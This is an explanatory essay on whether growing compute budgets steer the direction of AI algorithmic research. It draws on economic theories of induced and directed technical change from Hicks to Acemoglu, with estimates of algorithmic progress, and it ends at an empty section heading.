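# Induced innovation in AI: how compute budgets influence the direction of algorithmic research

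## The claim, and how algorithmic progress is measured

Induced innovation is the hypothesis that the relative prices and supplies of inputs influence which inventions people make. Economists first applied it to labour and machinery, arguing that high wages give inventors more reason to look for ways of using fewer workers. In artificial intelligence, the input is compute, the arithmetic that computers perform in training a model. The compute used to train leading AI systems has grown several-fold a year since about 2010, and over the same period researchers have found methods that get more capability out of each unit of it. The induced-innovation hypothesis holds that these methods partly depend on compute budgets, because researchers who have a great deal of compute, or expect to have it soon, look for methods that work well at that scale. Most accounts instead treat growing budgets and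 improving methods as separate causes of progress.

Very little of the literature addresses this claim directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises it in one paragraph of an appendix, as a possible explanation of another group's measurements, and lists directed technical change, the formal economic theory behind it, as future work. Any assessment of the claim has to start with how algorithmic progress is measured, because researchers infer that progress rather than observe it directly, and their methods make it easy to mistake growth in compute for invention.

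### Compute and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In training, a computer runs text through the function one fragment (a token) at a time and nudges the parameters so that the next prediction comes out a little better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the standard designs a good approximation is

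$$T \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens of training text, so its training took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, took $4.7 \times 10^{17}$, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures. Eight years separate the two models, and a factor of more than 600,000.

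Compute matters so much because its effect on performance follows a regular curve, known as a scaling law. The usual yardstick is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the loss of a family of models with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. The term in $N$ is the error from having too few parameters, and the term in $D$ is the error from having too little data. Researchers estimate the constants $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from training runs. The exponents are small, so each halving of the removable error takes many times the compute already used.

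A scaling law describes how performance improves with more compute when methods stay the same. Algorithmic progress shifts that curve, and is measured by the fall over time in the training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of capability. If a loss that took $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP last year takes $3 \times 10^{22}$ this year, progress was threefold. For a single new method, this ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because the usual estimates also include compute savings from better training data. For that reason, Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

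### Progress as a residual

Researchers can count FLOP and can test capabilities. They have no meter for the quality of methods, so they calculate it as what is left over. Cunningham and colleagues write the conventional model as

$$C = A \cdot T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = C/T$$

where $C$ is an index of capability that would rise in step with training compute $T$ if methods stood still. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, is whatever rise in $C$ the growth of $T$ does not account for.

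Economists have done the same with whole economies since 1957, when Robert Solow took the growth of American output and subtracted the growth of capital and of labour, weighting each by its share of income:

$$g_A = g_Y - s_K g_K - s_L g_L$$

The Solow residual is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income. Economists also call it total factor productivity growth and usually interpret it as technical progress. In AI, the scaling law takes the place of the income shares. It determines how much improvement the analyst attributes to the measured input, and the analyst counts the rest as progress.

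In both fields, the remainder captures the effect of anything left out of the measured inputs. In AI, this includes better data and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, for about 3 per cent of the training compute. An analyst who counts only the FLOP used to train DistilBERT, and not those used to train BERT, records a gain of thirtyfold or more.

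Researchers call the product $A \cdot T$ effective compute: by this measure, a developer with $10^{24}$ FLOP and methods three times as efficient as the old ones is as well off as a developer with $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the old methods. A further weakness of this measure is that it assumes the new methods have the same advantage at every budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption explicitly. It models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute and attributes all algorithmic progress to a parallel shift of the line. It notes that the slope may have changed instead, in which case the gain from better algorithms could be much larger for big budgets than for small ones, but it leaves the test to later work.

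How badly could the assumption mislead? Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case,

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

in which better methods help only as far as there is compute to make use of them. Suppose $A$ stays at 1,000 while $T$ rises from 10 to 100, in arbitrary units. Capability goes from 100 to 10,000. An analyst who believes in $C = A \cdot T$ divides by $T$, finds a residual of 10 at the start and 100 at the end, and reports a tenfold improvement in algorithms over a period in which nobody improved any. Real training need not obey this formula, but the example makes it plain that a residual can grow with no research behind it at all.

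### The estimates

The best-known application of the residual method to language models dates from 2024. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, together with each model's parameter count, training data and publication date. They then took Hoffmann's scaling law and replaced $N$ and $D$ with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar year $Y$, starting from a reference year $Y_0$:

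$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

A later model thus performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it does, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are the growth rates of these two effects that best fit the record. Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so compute efficiency grows at the rate $g_N + g_D$, and the compute requirement halves every $\ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)$ years. The preferred statistical model, one of about 90 tried, gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). If the requirement halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, which later writers generally round to three.

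The same paper is the source of an often-repeated figure, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. The figure comes from extrapolating the estimated trend from 2014 to 2023, though it is sometimes dated 2012–2023, the span of the dataset. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that recent methods may do little for small models. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over those years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, with physical compute accounting for slightly under two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the performance gains to scaling and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. Both calculations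 assume that compute and algorithms contribute separately. If some of the methods exist only because more compute was coming, both calculations understate compute's contribution.

Those figures stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text. Developers have since put much of their effort into post-training, the later phase that includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. In February 2026 Ho estimated progress across all training at about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. He describes this as a personal best guess that might be different on another day. The published estimates he surveyed range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including error bars, and statistical bias may have made the 2024 figure too high or too low.

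Much of the spread in estimates comes from thin data. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through those two points implies progress of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million-fold, a year. Comparisons over longer periods give lower estimates. Ho estimates 2× to 5× a year by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, or about 2.5× a year. That figure covers only pre-training, and only for a small model.

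Compute is much easier to measure than algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending and partly through better hardware. Its earlier analysis of 2010 to 2022 found about 4× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives about 5× a year for the most compute-intensive models, and 2× to 6× for algorithmic efficiency.

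If algorithmic efficiency multiplied by 2.8 each year and compute by 4.4, algorithms supplied about two-fifths of the yearly growth in effective compute, again on a logarithmic scale. With Ho's 10× for efficiency and 5× for compute, they supplied about three-fifths. The 2024 figure leaves out post-training, so the difference is not evidence that algorithmic progress has sped up. It matters more here that compute and measured efficiency have both grown every year for over a decade, because any two quantities that rise every year will correlate. In the 2024 formula, efficiency depends only on the date. Ho and colleagues note that developers introduced new algorithms and larger scale at the same time, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

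### How more compute can raise measured progress

More compute can raise the residual in several ways, only one of which involves what researchers choose to invent.

The realisation effect is the increase in an existing method's measured gain when somebody runs it with more compute. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, may be an example. It became the standard for language models, replacing older designs such as the LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in small experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens as training compute grows. If the same holds at larger scales, developers who trained ever larger transformers after 2017 would have got a growing gain from a single invention.

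The direction effect is a change in what researchers work on that occurs because they have more compute or expect to have it. For example, a team might have to choose between a trick that makes models of today's size 20 per cent cheaper to train and a new design that does nothing at that size but might halve the cost of a model a hundred times larger. The new design is worth the team's time only if someone is going to train the larger model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have produced algorithms suited to large scale because it was scaling up. They also suggest that researchers facing a long-term limit on compute might instead learn to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. They offer this as a possible reading of the evidence and do not test it.

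They also remark that researchers short of compute could not validate large-scale algorithms even if they thought of them. This is a different mechanism, the experiment effect, in which more compute speeds up discovery of every kind by letting researchers test more ideas or test them at larger sizes. Ho quotes a remark by Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A laboratory without enough compute for large tests has to guess which ones will hold up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI devoted about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

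If every laboratory's compute increased tenfold tomorrow, the realisation effect would show up in the next training run. The experiment effect would take longer and would bring more discoveries of the kinds researchers were already looking for. The direction effect, which is the only one of the three that is induced innovation, would change what they looked for. All three effects look the same in a time series of residuals.

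### The argument

The case for induced innovation in AI rests on four premises.

1. A larger compute budget raises the payoff to compute-using research, meaning research whose results make extra compute more valuable relative to other inputs.
2. Methods exist whose gains grow with compute.
3. Researchers respond to the payoff.
4. Compute budgets grew largely for reasons other than the algorithms themselves.

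Therefore part of measured algorithmic progress is a response to compute growth.

These premises have very different kinds of support. Economic models imply that bigger budgets favour compute-using research, but this result depends on how easily other inputs can replace compute. Measurements show that some methods gain with scale, though they come from small training runs. Whether researchers respond to the payoff is a question about their motives, and the evidence on it is historical and often indirect.

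The direction of causation depends on why compute budgets grew. If investors paid for compute because transformers worked so well, then the algorithms drove the budgets. Epoch AI's finding that most of the growth in compute came from spending makes it harder to treat the budgets as an outside cause. A fall in chip prices might count as one, but people consider how well the methods work when they decide how much to spend.

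The conclusion is only that compute budgets partly shape the direction of algorithmic research, and their share of the influence could be a tenth or nine-tenths. It is also easy to draw too quickly. The realisation effect is the best-measured part of the argument, but methods whose gains grow with compute are enough to produce it, even if researchers never considered their budgets.

The size of that part matters for forecasts of self-improving AI. Ho points out that forecasters have generally credited past algorithmic progress to research effort, sometimes together with experiment compute. They have then asked what happens when machines supply the effort. If growth in training compute produced some of that progress, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the historical record implies, unless they found methods better suited to a fixed budget.

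## Hicks's hypothesis that scarcity directs invention

The British economist John Hicks stated the hypothesis in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) to explain why inventions replaced workers far more often than machines. He argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that uses less of whatever has become more expensive. If capital accumulates faster than the workforce grows, wages rise relative to the cost of machinery, and inventors look for ways to manage with fewer workers.

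Hicks called these inventions induced, to distinguish them from autonomous inventions, which have causes other than prices. Flatau (2002), in *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*, credits the same chapter with introducing the elasticity of substitution, the standard measure of how easily one input replaces another. Hicks soon turned against *The Theory of Wages* and let it go out of print because his views had changed. When it reappeared in 1963, he described it as a juvenile work, but the hypothesis and his way of classifying inventions survived.

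### Labour-saving, capital-saving and neutral

The classification is based on each input's marginal product, which is the extra output a firm gets from one more unit of that input. Suppose one more worker would add 10 units of output a day, and one more machine would also add 10. A neutral invention raises both figures in the same proportion, say to 12. A labour-saving invention raises the machine's figure by more than the worker's, say to 14 against 11, and a capital-saving invention does the reverse. The comparison holds the firm's stock of workers and machines fixed. A labour-saving invention can still raise the marginal product of labour, as it does here from 10 to 11.

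The economist W. E. G. Salter preferred a test based on what firms buy. Hold the prices of inputs fixed, and compare the cheapest mix before and after the invention. A workshop that makes 100 chairs a day with 10 workers and 10 machines might afterwards do it most cheaply with 8 of each (neutral), with 5 workers and 8 machines (labour-saving), or with 8 workers and 5 machines (capital-saving). Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*, point out that the two tests put an invention in the same class under standard assumptions, such as constant returns to scale. For small changes the size of the bias differs only by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$:

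$$\Delta \ln \frac{K}{L}\bigg|_{\text{prices fixed}} = \sigma \cdot \Delta \ln \frac{MP_K}{MP_L}\bigg|_{K/L \text{ fixed}}$$

Here $K$ and $L$ are the amounts of capital and labour, and $MP_K$ and $MP_L$ are their marginal products. Compute-using innovation is Hicks's labour-saving invention with compute in place of capital.

### American factories

The best-known application of the idea is to the nineteenth-century United States. The economic historian John Habakkuk argued in 1962 that cheap, fertile land gave Americans a good living as farmers, so manufacturers had to pay high wages to attract workers, which led them to look for machinery that needed fewer hands. Rothbarth had made much the same case in 1946.

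Peter Temin objected that neither of them had distinguished using more machinery per worker from using better machinery. A manufacturer who faces high wages will buy more of the machines already on the market, which requires no invention. Other historians suggested that American firms were only quicker to install designs that the British also had, or that American methods depended on plentiful natural resources and cheap horsepower. Interest rates in America were high as well as wages, so capital was not obviously a cheap alternative to labour.

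Temin's complaint applies to the whole hypothesis. In economic theory, factor substitution is a choice among methods that firms already know, and innovation adds a new method. Hicks later admitted that he had not made clear which of the two he meant by an induced invention. An AI laboratory is substituting if it trains a larger transformer because chips have become cheaper, and innovating in response to a price if it looks for a successor to the transformer because it expects cheaper chips. The distinction is hard to draw in practice because few firms keep fully worked-out methods that they have never used. Nathan Rosenberg, another historian of technology, argued that the options firms now have for substitution came from earlier research.

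### Salter's objection

Salter's own attack on the hypothesis, published in 1960, went deeper. A firm that minimises its costs adjusts its inputs until the last pound spent on labour yields as much output as the last pound spent on capital:

$$\frac{MP_L}{w} = \frac{MP_K}{r}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ the cost of hiring a machine. Suppose the wage is £20 a day and a machine costs £5, and that the last worker adds £20 of output and the last machine £5. Now the wage doubles. The firm sheds workers until the last one it keeps adds £40, and from then on a pound spent on labour again buys as much as a pound spent on machines. Labour costs more than it used to, but relative to what it yields it is no more expensive than capital.

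Salter concluded that "the entrepreneur is interested in reducing costs in total, not particular costs". A firm choosing between an invention that cuts its wage bill by £100 a week and one that cuts its machinery bill by the same amount has no reason to prefer the first, however high wages are. If so, it is unclear why expensive labour would lead inventors to look for ways to save it.

Thirtle and Ruttan call the disagreement semantic. Salter counted a design as already available if engineers could work it out from existing science, so he classed as substitution much of what other economists called innovation. This difference in definitions explains part of the disagreement, but it does not answer the question about the £100.

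William Fellner answered that a firm that expects wages to keep rising will value a labour-saving method at more than it would save at today's wage, even if its mix of inputs is optimal at today's prices. A more general reply is that firms value equal savings equally, but some lines of research are likely to save more than others. A method that cuts labour needs by a tenth saves £100 a week for a firm with a weekly wage bill of £1,000, and £200 for one with a bill of £2,000.

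### Kennedy's frontier

Charles Kennedy built a model on this point in 1964. He assumed that a firm can make its labour more efficient or its capital more efficient, and that faster progress on one means slower progress on the other. Write $g_L$ for the yearly growth in the efficiency of labour and $g_K$ for that of capital. The innovation possibility frontier is the curve of the best combinations the firm can reach:

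$$g_L = \phi(g_K)$$

The function $\phi$ slopes downward and gets steeper as the firm pursues more capital efficiency, so each further gain requires giving up more labour efficiency than the last.

The firm then picks the point on the curve that reduces its unit costs fastest. A gain in the efficiency of an input matters in proportion to what the firm spends on that input. If $s$ is capital's share of costs, the rate of cost reduction, in the form given by Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, is

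$$R = (1-s)\,g_L + s\,g_K$$

This is largest where the slope of the frontier equals $-s/(1-s)$. At that point, shifting a little effort in either direction would lose the firm as much as it gained.

Suppose the frontier is a quarter-circle, $g_L^2 + g_K^2 = 25$, where $g_L$ and $g_K$ are the annual growth rates of labour and capital efficiency in per cent. A firm that improved only labour efficiency could raise it by 5 per cent a year. If labour accounts for 60 per cent of costs, the best choice is 4.2 per cent for labour and 2.8 per cent for capital. If labour's share rises to 80 per cent, the best choice shifts to 4.9 per cent for labour and 1.2 per cent for capital.

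In Kennedy's model, a firm cares only about total cost, as Salter insisted, but still directs its research toward the input on which it spends most. A higher price doesn't always raise an input's share of costs. When wages double, labour's share rises only if workers are hard to replace, meaning the elasticity of substitution is below 1. If machines replace workers easily, firms cut employment so much that the wage bill falls as a share of costs, and they shift their research toward capital. Kennedy considered the case of an elasticity below 1, in which making labour more efficient is also labour-saving in Hicks's sense.

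One of his aims was to explain why the shares of wages and profits in national income had stayed fairly constant. In his model, a high labour share leads firms to improve the efficiency of labour. This makes labour effectively more plentiful and brings its share back down, until the shares stop moving.

### Ahmad's choice among projects

Ahmad's 1966 version defines an innovation possibility curve instead of using cost shares. The curve includes every production method a firm expects it could develop with a fixed amount of inventive skill and time, and the firm must choose which to develop. Suppose it can pursue only one of three research projects, each leading to a different way of making the same daily output.

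| Project | Workers needed | Machines needed | Daily cost if both cost £10 | Daily cost if workers cost £30 and machines £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | £120 | £300 |
| B | 5 | 5 | £100 | £200 |
| C | 3 | 9 | £120 | £180 |

At equal prices the firm chooses project B. If wages are three times as high, it chooses C, purely to minimise total cost. A firm that has already finished B when wages rise can at first make only the substitutions B's method allows, and it makes the larger adjustment in its next round of research.

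Ahmad warned that factors other than prices could influence the direction of invention. If scientific advances happened to make labour-saving methods easier to find in each decade, technology would become more labour-saving even at constant wages. An observer who saw wages and mechanisation rise together would then wrongly attribute the mechanisation to wages instead of scientific advances.

Hans Binswanger later modeled the cost of research explicitly. He found that a firm should do more research to save an input when the present value of its expected spending on that input rises, and less when that kind of research becomes costlier or less productive. The input's current price and current cost share both affect expected spending, but neither is enough to determine how much research the firm should do.

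### Where the frontier comes from

William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that Kennedy's frontier had no basis in how research works. Kennedy explained the direction of technical change by the shape of a curve that he had assumed, and he did not say how a firm finds the curve or learns where it stands on it.

The model also assumes that the frontier stays in place regardless of what firms have done before. A firm that has spent thirty years reducing its need for labour must find the next 5 per cent reduction as easy as the first. Nordhaus dropped this assumption and let each kind of improvement become harder as it approached a limit. Kennedy's steady growth path was then possible only if technology happened to change in the right direction on its own. Binswanger thought no real research process could produce a frontier of Kennedy's kind.

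Another problem is who pays for the research. Kennedy assumed that firms seek the fastest immediate reduction in costs. Acemoglu agrees with Nordhaus and Paul Samuelson that this goal is hard to justify, since a firm ought to maximise the discounted value of its profits. But a firm that can choose its technology as well as its inputs has increasing returns. If it doubles its workers and machines and also doubles the efficiency of both, its output quadruples. Such a firm would keep growing until competition disappeared. Nordhaus had earlier remarked that competition could survive in these models only if "a new book of blueprints falls from the sky every period". In Acemoglu's later theory of directed technical change, separate firms do the inventing and earn monopoly profits from it, which avoids the problem.

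Ahmad's basic point still holds despite Nordhaus's criticism, because a firm choosing between research projects will take input prices into account. But the criticism does mean that nobody can predict how strongly research will respond to those prices without knowing which alternatives were feasible. For AI, nobody has a list of the methods that researchers could have found with the same effort but did not.

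### Farming in Japan and the United States

Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan ran the first statistical test of the hypothesis, using farming records from Japan and the United States from 1880 to 1960. They distinguished mechanical technology, such as the reaper and the combine harvester, which lets one worker farm more land, from biological technology, such as seed that responds well to fertiliser, which raises the yield of each hectare. The hypothesis predicts that cheap fertiliser will lead plant breeders to develop such seed, and that expensive labour will lead engineers to develop machinery.

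For the biological side, they regressed the logarithm of fertiliser use per hectare on the logarithms of two price ratios. The hypothesis implies that farmers use less fertiliser when it is expensive relative to land, and more when labour is expensive relative to land. The results agreed strongly with this prediction, although the Japanese evidence as a whole was less convincing than the American. Other researchers then added Britain, Denmark, France and Germany, splitting the French and German records into two periods each and bringing the total to eight cases.

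The evidence on mechanical technology supported the hypothesis less well. In all eight cases farmers used more machinery per worker when machinery was cheap relative to labour, but the coefficient on the price of land relative to labour had the wrong sign in two of the eight. In the equations for land per worker, it had the wrong sign in most cases. Ruttan and his colleagues attributed this to an innate labour-saving bias in what engineers were able to invent. They may be right, but that would mean that what Hicks called autonomous invention played a large role.

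The regressions are weak evidence of causation. Farmers would buy more fertiliser when its price fell even if no breeder had produced a new seed, and Thirtle and Ruttan acknowledge that these simple tests do not separate substitution from innovation. Kislev and Peterson explained the growth of American farms, and of land per worker, by price changes without any technical change. Hayami and Ruttan replied with a model that splits the change in each input's cost share into substitution and innovation, and found that both mattered. The prices also depended on invention, since fertiliser became cheap partly because chemists had found better ways to make it.

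Ruttan and his colleagues tried to isolate innovation another way, by calculating how large the elasticity of substitution would have to be for substitution alone to explain the observed changes in land per worker. If this figure was far above econometric estimates of the elasticity, they concluded that technical change had been biased. By this test, American farming became strongly labour-saving after 1880, as the hypothesis implies. But Japan, Britain, France and Denmark also had periods of labour-saving change when wages were falling relative to land prices. Imported American machinery may explain some of this. If so, American prices influenced what farmers used in countries where relative prices were different.

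Thirtle and Ruttan judge that the agricultural studies as a whole leave little doubt that input prices are related to the direction of technical change. Ruttan had helped to develop the hypothesis, but the survey also reports results that went against it. Outside farming, Bloom's survey of industry found little sign that union pressure for higher wages led to labour-saving changes, although it did seem to raise the total number of discoveries. Piore interviewed engineers and personnel specialists in manufacturing and reached the same negative conclusion about labour-saving. Bloom and Piore asked people in industry about the effect directly, which was not possible with the farm regressions.

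### Energy prices and patents

Patents can help distinguish innovation from substitution because they record new inventions, not purchases of existing products such as insulation. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate the effect of energy prices on inventions in 11 energy technologies. The period includes the price rises of the two 1970s oil shocks and the fall in prices that followed.

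Popp also had to account for the supply of ideas, because a field might produce many patents either when energy is expensive or when a recent discovery has made improvements easier. Each patent cites the earlier ones on which it builds, and he used these citations to measure how useful the existing knowledge in each field was to later inventors. Both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge had strongly significant positive effects on patenting. When he left out the knowledge measure, he underestimated the effect of prices.

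The energy patents are better evidence of cause than the farm regressions. Wars and oil producers' decisions moved energy prices sharply in those years, and inventors of efficient furnaces had no part in either. The effect of energy prices is harder to separate from the effects of the new regulations and public alarm that came with them. Patents also vary enormously in value, so counting them does not measure the energy saved.

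A shift in the direction of invention should also reduce invention somewhere else. *What do we know about environmental innovation* (2019), by the American think tank ITIF, cites a study in which a 10 per cent rise in fuel prices increased clean innovation by 10 per cent and reduced innovation in dirty technologies by 6 per cent. A general rise in invention could not produce that pattern. ITIF adds that scholars use patents and research spending to measure innovation because they lack better measures.

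The energy studies show that a large change in an input's price can redirect commercial invention within a couple of decades. AI researchers may not respond the same way, because many of them work in universities or publish their methods openly, and their reward for a good idea may be reputation more than lower costs.

### What cheaper compute should do

The price of an arithmetic operation has fallen for decades relative to the salaries of the people who design AI models. Taken literally, Hicks's hypothesis implies that researchers have had less and less reason to look for compute-saving methods, and more reason to look for methods that use compute freely and save researchers' time or hand-labelled data.

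A new method can reduce the compute needed for a task and still be compute-using in Hicks's sense. Suppose the old way of reaching some capability took 100 units of compute and 10 years of researchers' time, and the new way, at the same prices, takes 50 units and 2 years. The compute requirement has halved, which counts as twofold algorithmic progress, but compute per researcher-year has risen from 10 units to 25, so the new method is compute-using. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of nearly three a year, but data on training compute alone cannot show whether research has leaned toward saving compute or away from it.

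The literal reading also considers only the price of compute, whereas the incentive to save compute depends on its share of costs in Kennedy's model and on the expected bill in Binswanger's. Epoch AI's figures show that developers have raised their spending on compute even as each operation became cheaper. A laboratory whose largest expense is compute has good reason to economise on it at almost any price per operation, and so does a laboratory that cannot get all the chips it wants. Cheaper compute could therefore strengthen the search for compute-saving methods if developers buy so much more of it that their total bill rises.

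Hicks's hypothesis predicts the direction of research, not its overall speed, which depends on how many people do research and how productive they are. If the number of AI researchers grew from 1,000 to 5,000 while the share working on compute-saving methods fell from 40 per cent to 20 per cent, the number working on them would still rise from 400 to 1,000.

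## Directed technical change, and what it predicts when compute is abundant

Hicks's hypothesis is about the price of an input. The modern theory, directed technical change, which Acemoglu developed in papers from 1998 onward, also accounts for its quantity. An invention that makes an input more productive earns its inventor more when people use a lot of that input. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, calls this the market-size effect. It favours the abundant input, while the price effect, which is close to Hicks's idea, favours the scarce one. When compute becomes plentiful and cheap, the two effects give researchers opposing incentives, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which is stronger.

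### How the model works

Take two inputs, $Z$ and $L$. Acemoglu first had in mind the labour of college graduates and that of other workers. Here $Z$ is compute and $L$ is whatever a laboratory combines with it. Output is

$$Y = \left[\gamma (A_L L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)(A_Z Z)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of each input and $A_L$ and $A_Z$ are their efficiencies. An invention augments compute if it raises $A_Z$. Doubling $A_Z$ does as much for output as doubling the amount of compute.

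To explain how $A_L$ and $A_Z$ change, Acemoglu describes a small economy. Firms make the final product from two intermediate goods. One takes compute and machines that work only with compute, and the other takes $L$ and machines that work only with $L$. A machine here means any invention, and $A_Z$ and $A_L$ count the types of machine available for each input. Every inventor has a monopoly on his machine. The profit from a new machine for compute, relative to the profit from a new machine for $L$, is

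$$\frac{\pi_Z}{\pi_L} = \left(\frac{p_Z}{p_L}\right)^{1/\beta} \times \frac{Z}{L}$$

where $p_Z$ and $p_L$ are the prices of the two intermediate goods and $\beta$ is the input's share of the cost of making them, with machines accounting for the rest. The price term is the price effect, and $Z/L$ is the market-size effect.

Suppose compute quadruples relative to $L$. The market-size term quadruples too. The compute-intensive good also becomes more plentiful, so its price falls by an amount that depends on σ. If σ is 2, buyers readily use more of the good, and the price term falls only to 1/2 of its earlier value. Inventing for compute then becomes $4 \times 1/2 = 2$ times as profitable as before, relative to inventing for $L$. If σ is 0.5, buyers have little use for more of the compute-intensive good without more of the other good. The price term falls to 1/16 of its earlier value, and inventing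 for compute becomes only a quarter as profitable as before, relative to inventing for $L$.

Researchers move to the side that pays more. As they add machines there, the profit on each new one falls, and they stop moving when both sides pay the same for the same effort. In the long run this gives

$$\frac{A_Z}{A_L} \propto \left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

At σ = 2, a fourfold increase in relative compute leads researchers to augment compute until $A_Z/A_L$ has risen fourfold. At σ = 0.5 they augment the other input instead, and the ratio falls by half. At σ = 1 the price and market-size effects cancel. If past work on an input makes further work on it easier, the response is larger than this formula gives.

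In Acemoglu's equations, $A_Z/A_L$ ends up proportional to total spending on compute divided by total spending on $L$. As in Kennedy's model, researchers therefore favor the input that accounts for more spending.

### Augmenting compute and being biased toward it

An invention can augment an input and still reduce the value of having more of it. Suppose a bakery needs one baker at each oven, and an engineer makes every oven bake twice as fast. The bakers can no longer keep up, so the owner gains little from another oven and much from another baker, which means the invention is biased toward bakers even though it augments ovens.

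Bias concerns relative marginal products, as in Hicks's classification. From the production function,

$$\frac{MP_Z}{MP_L} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\frac{A_Z}{A_L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{-\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

An invention is biased toward compute, or compute-using, if it raises this ratio while $Z$ and $L$ stay fixed. When σ is above 1, raising $A_Z$ does that. When σ is below 1, as with the ovens, the exponent on $A_Z/A_L$ is negative, so raising $A_L$ increases the ratio instead.

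When relative compute rises fourfold, $A_Z/A_L$ rises to 4 at σ = 2, and the technology term is $4^{1/2} = 2$. At σ = 0.5, $A_Z/A_L$ falls to 0.5, and the technology term is $0.5^{-1} = 2$. In both cases researchers double the marginal product of compute relative to that of $L$, with input quantities held fixed, even though they work on compute when σ = 2 and on $L$ when σ = 0.5.

| σ | $A_Z/A_L$ in the long run | Relative marginal product of compute before research responds | Effect of the new technology | Relative marginal product in the long run |
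|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×0.5 | ×1/16 | ×2 | ×1/8 |
| 1 | ×1 | ×1/4 | ×1 | ×1/4 |
| 2 | ×4 | ×1/2 | ×2 | ×1 |
| 3 | ×16 | ×0.63 | ×6.3 | ×4 |

The technology effect is $(Z/L)^{(\sigma-1)^2/\sigma}$, and its exponent can't be negative because the numerator is a square. Technology therefore shifts toward whichever input has become more abundant, which is called weak bias, except at σ = 1, where it doesn't shift. Under strong bias, the technology effect outweighs the ordinary effect of greater supply, so compute's relative marginal product is higher than it was before compute became abundant. That requires σ above 2, or somewhat less if past work makes further work easier. Acemoglu wanted to explain a case of this kind in the American labour market. The supply of college graduates grew quickly from around 1970, and their pay advantage fell at first, then rose well above its old level in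 the 1980s.

In this model, larger compute budgets favour compute-using research at almost any σ, which supports the first premise of the argument. But the form of that research depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, researchers respond to abundant compute by finding ways to get more out of data or their own time, and someone looking only for inventions about compute would miss this response. The usual formula $C = A \cdot T$ can't determine which form the research takes because it has no second input.

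Acemoglu (2007), in *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, proves weak bias for any economy in which inventors can only augment one input or the other. If inventors can change technology in other ways, Acemoglu notes, it is easy to construct examples in which an input becomes more abundant and technology becomes biased against it. The proof therefore doesn't cover the AI methods that matter most to the induced-innovation argument. Their advantage grows with scale, whereas a compute-augmenting method multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Only a weaker result holds for them: under mild conditions, a greater supply of compute leads to technology that raises compute's own marginal product, though perhaps not relative to other inputs.

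### Evidence from drugs and cotton

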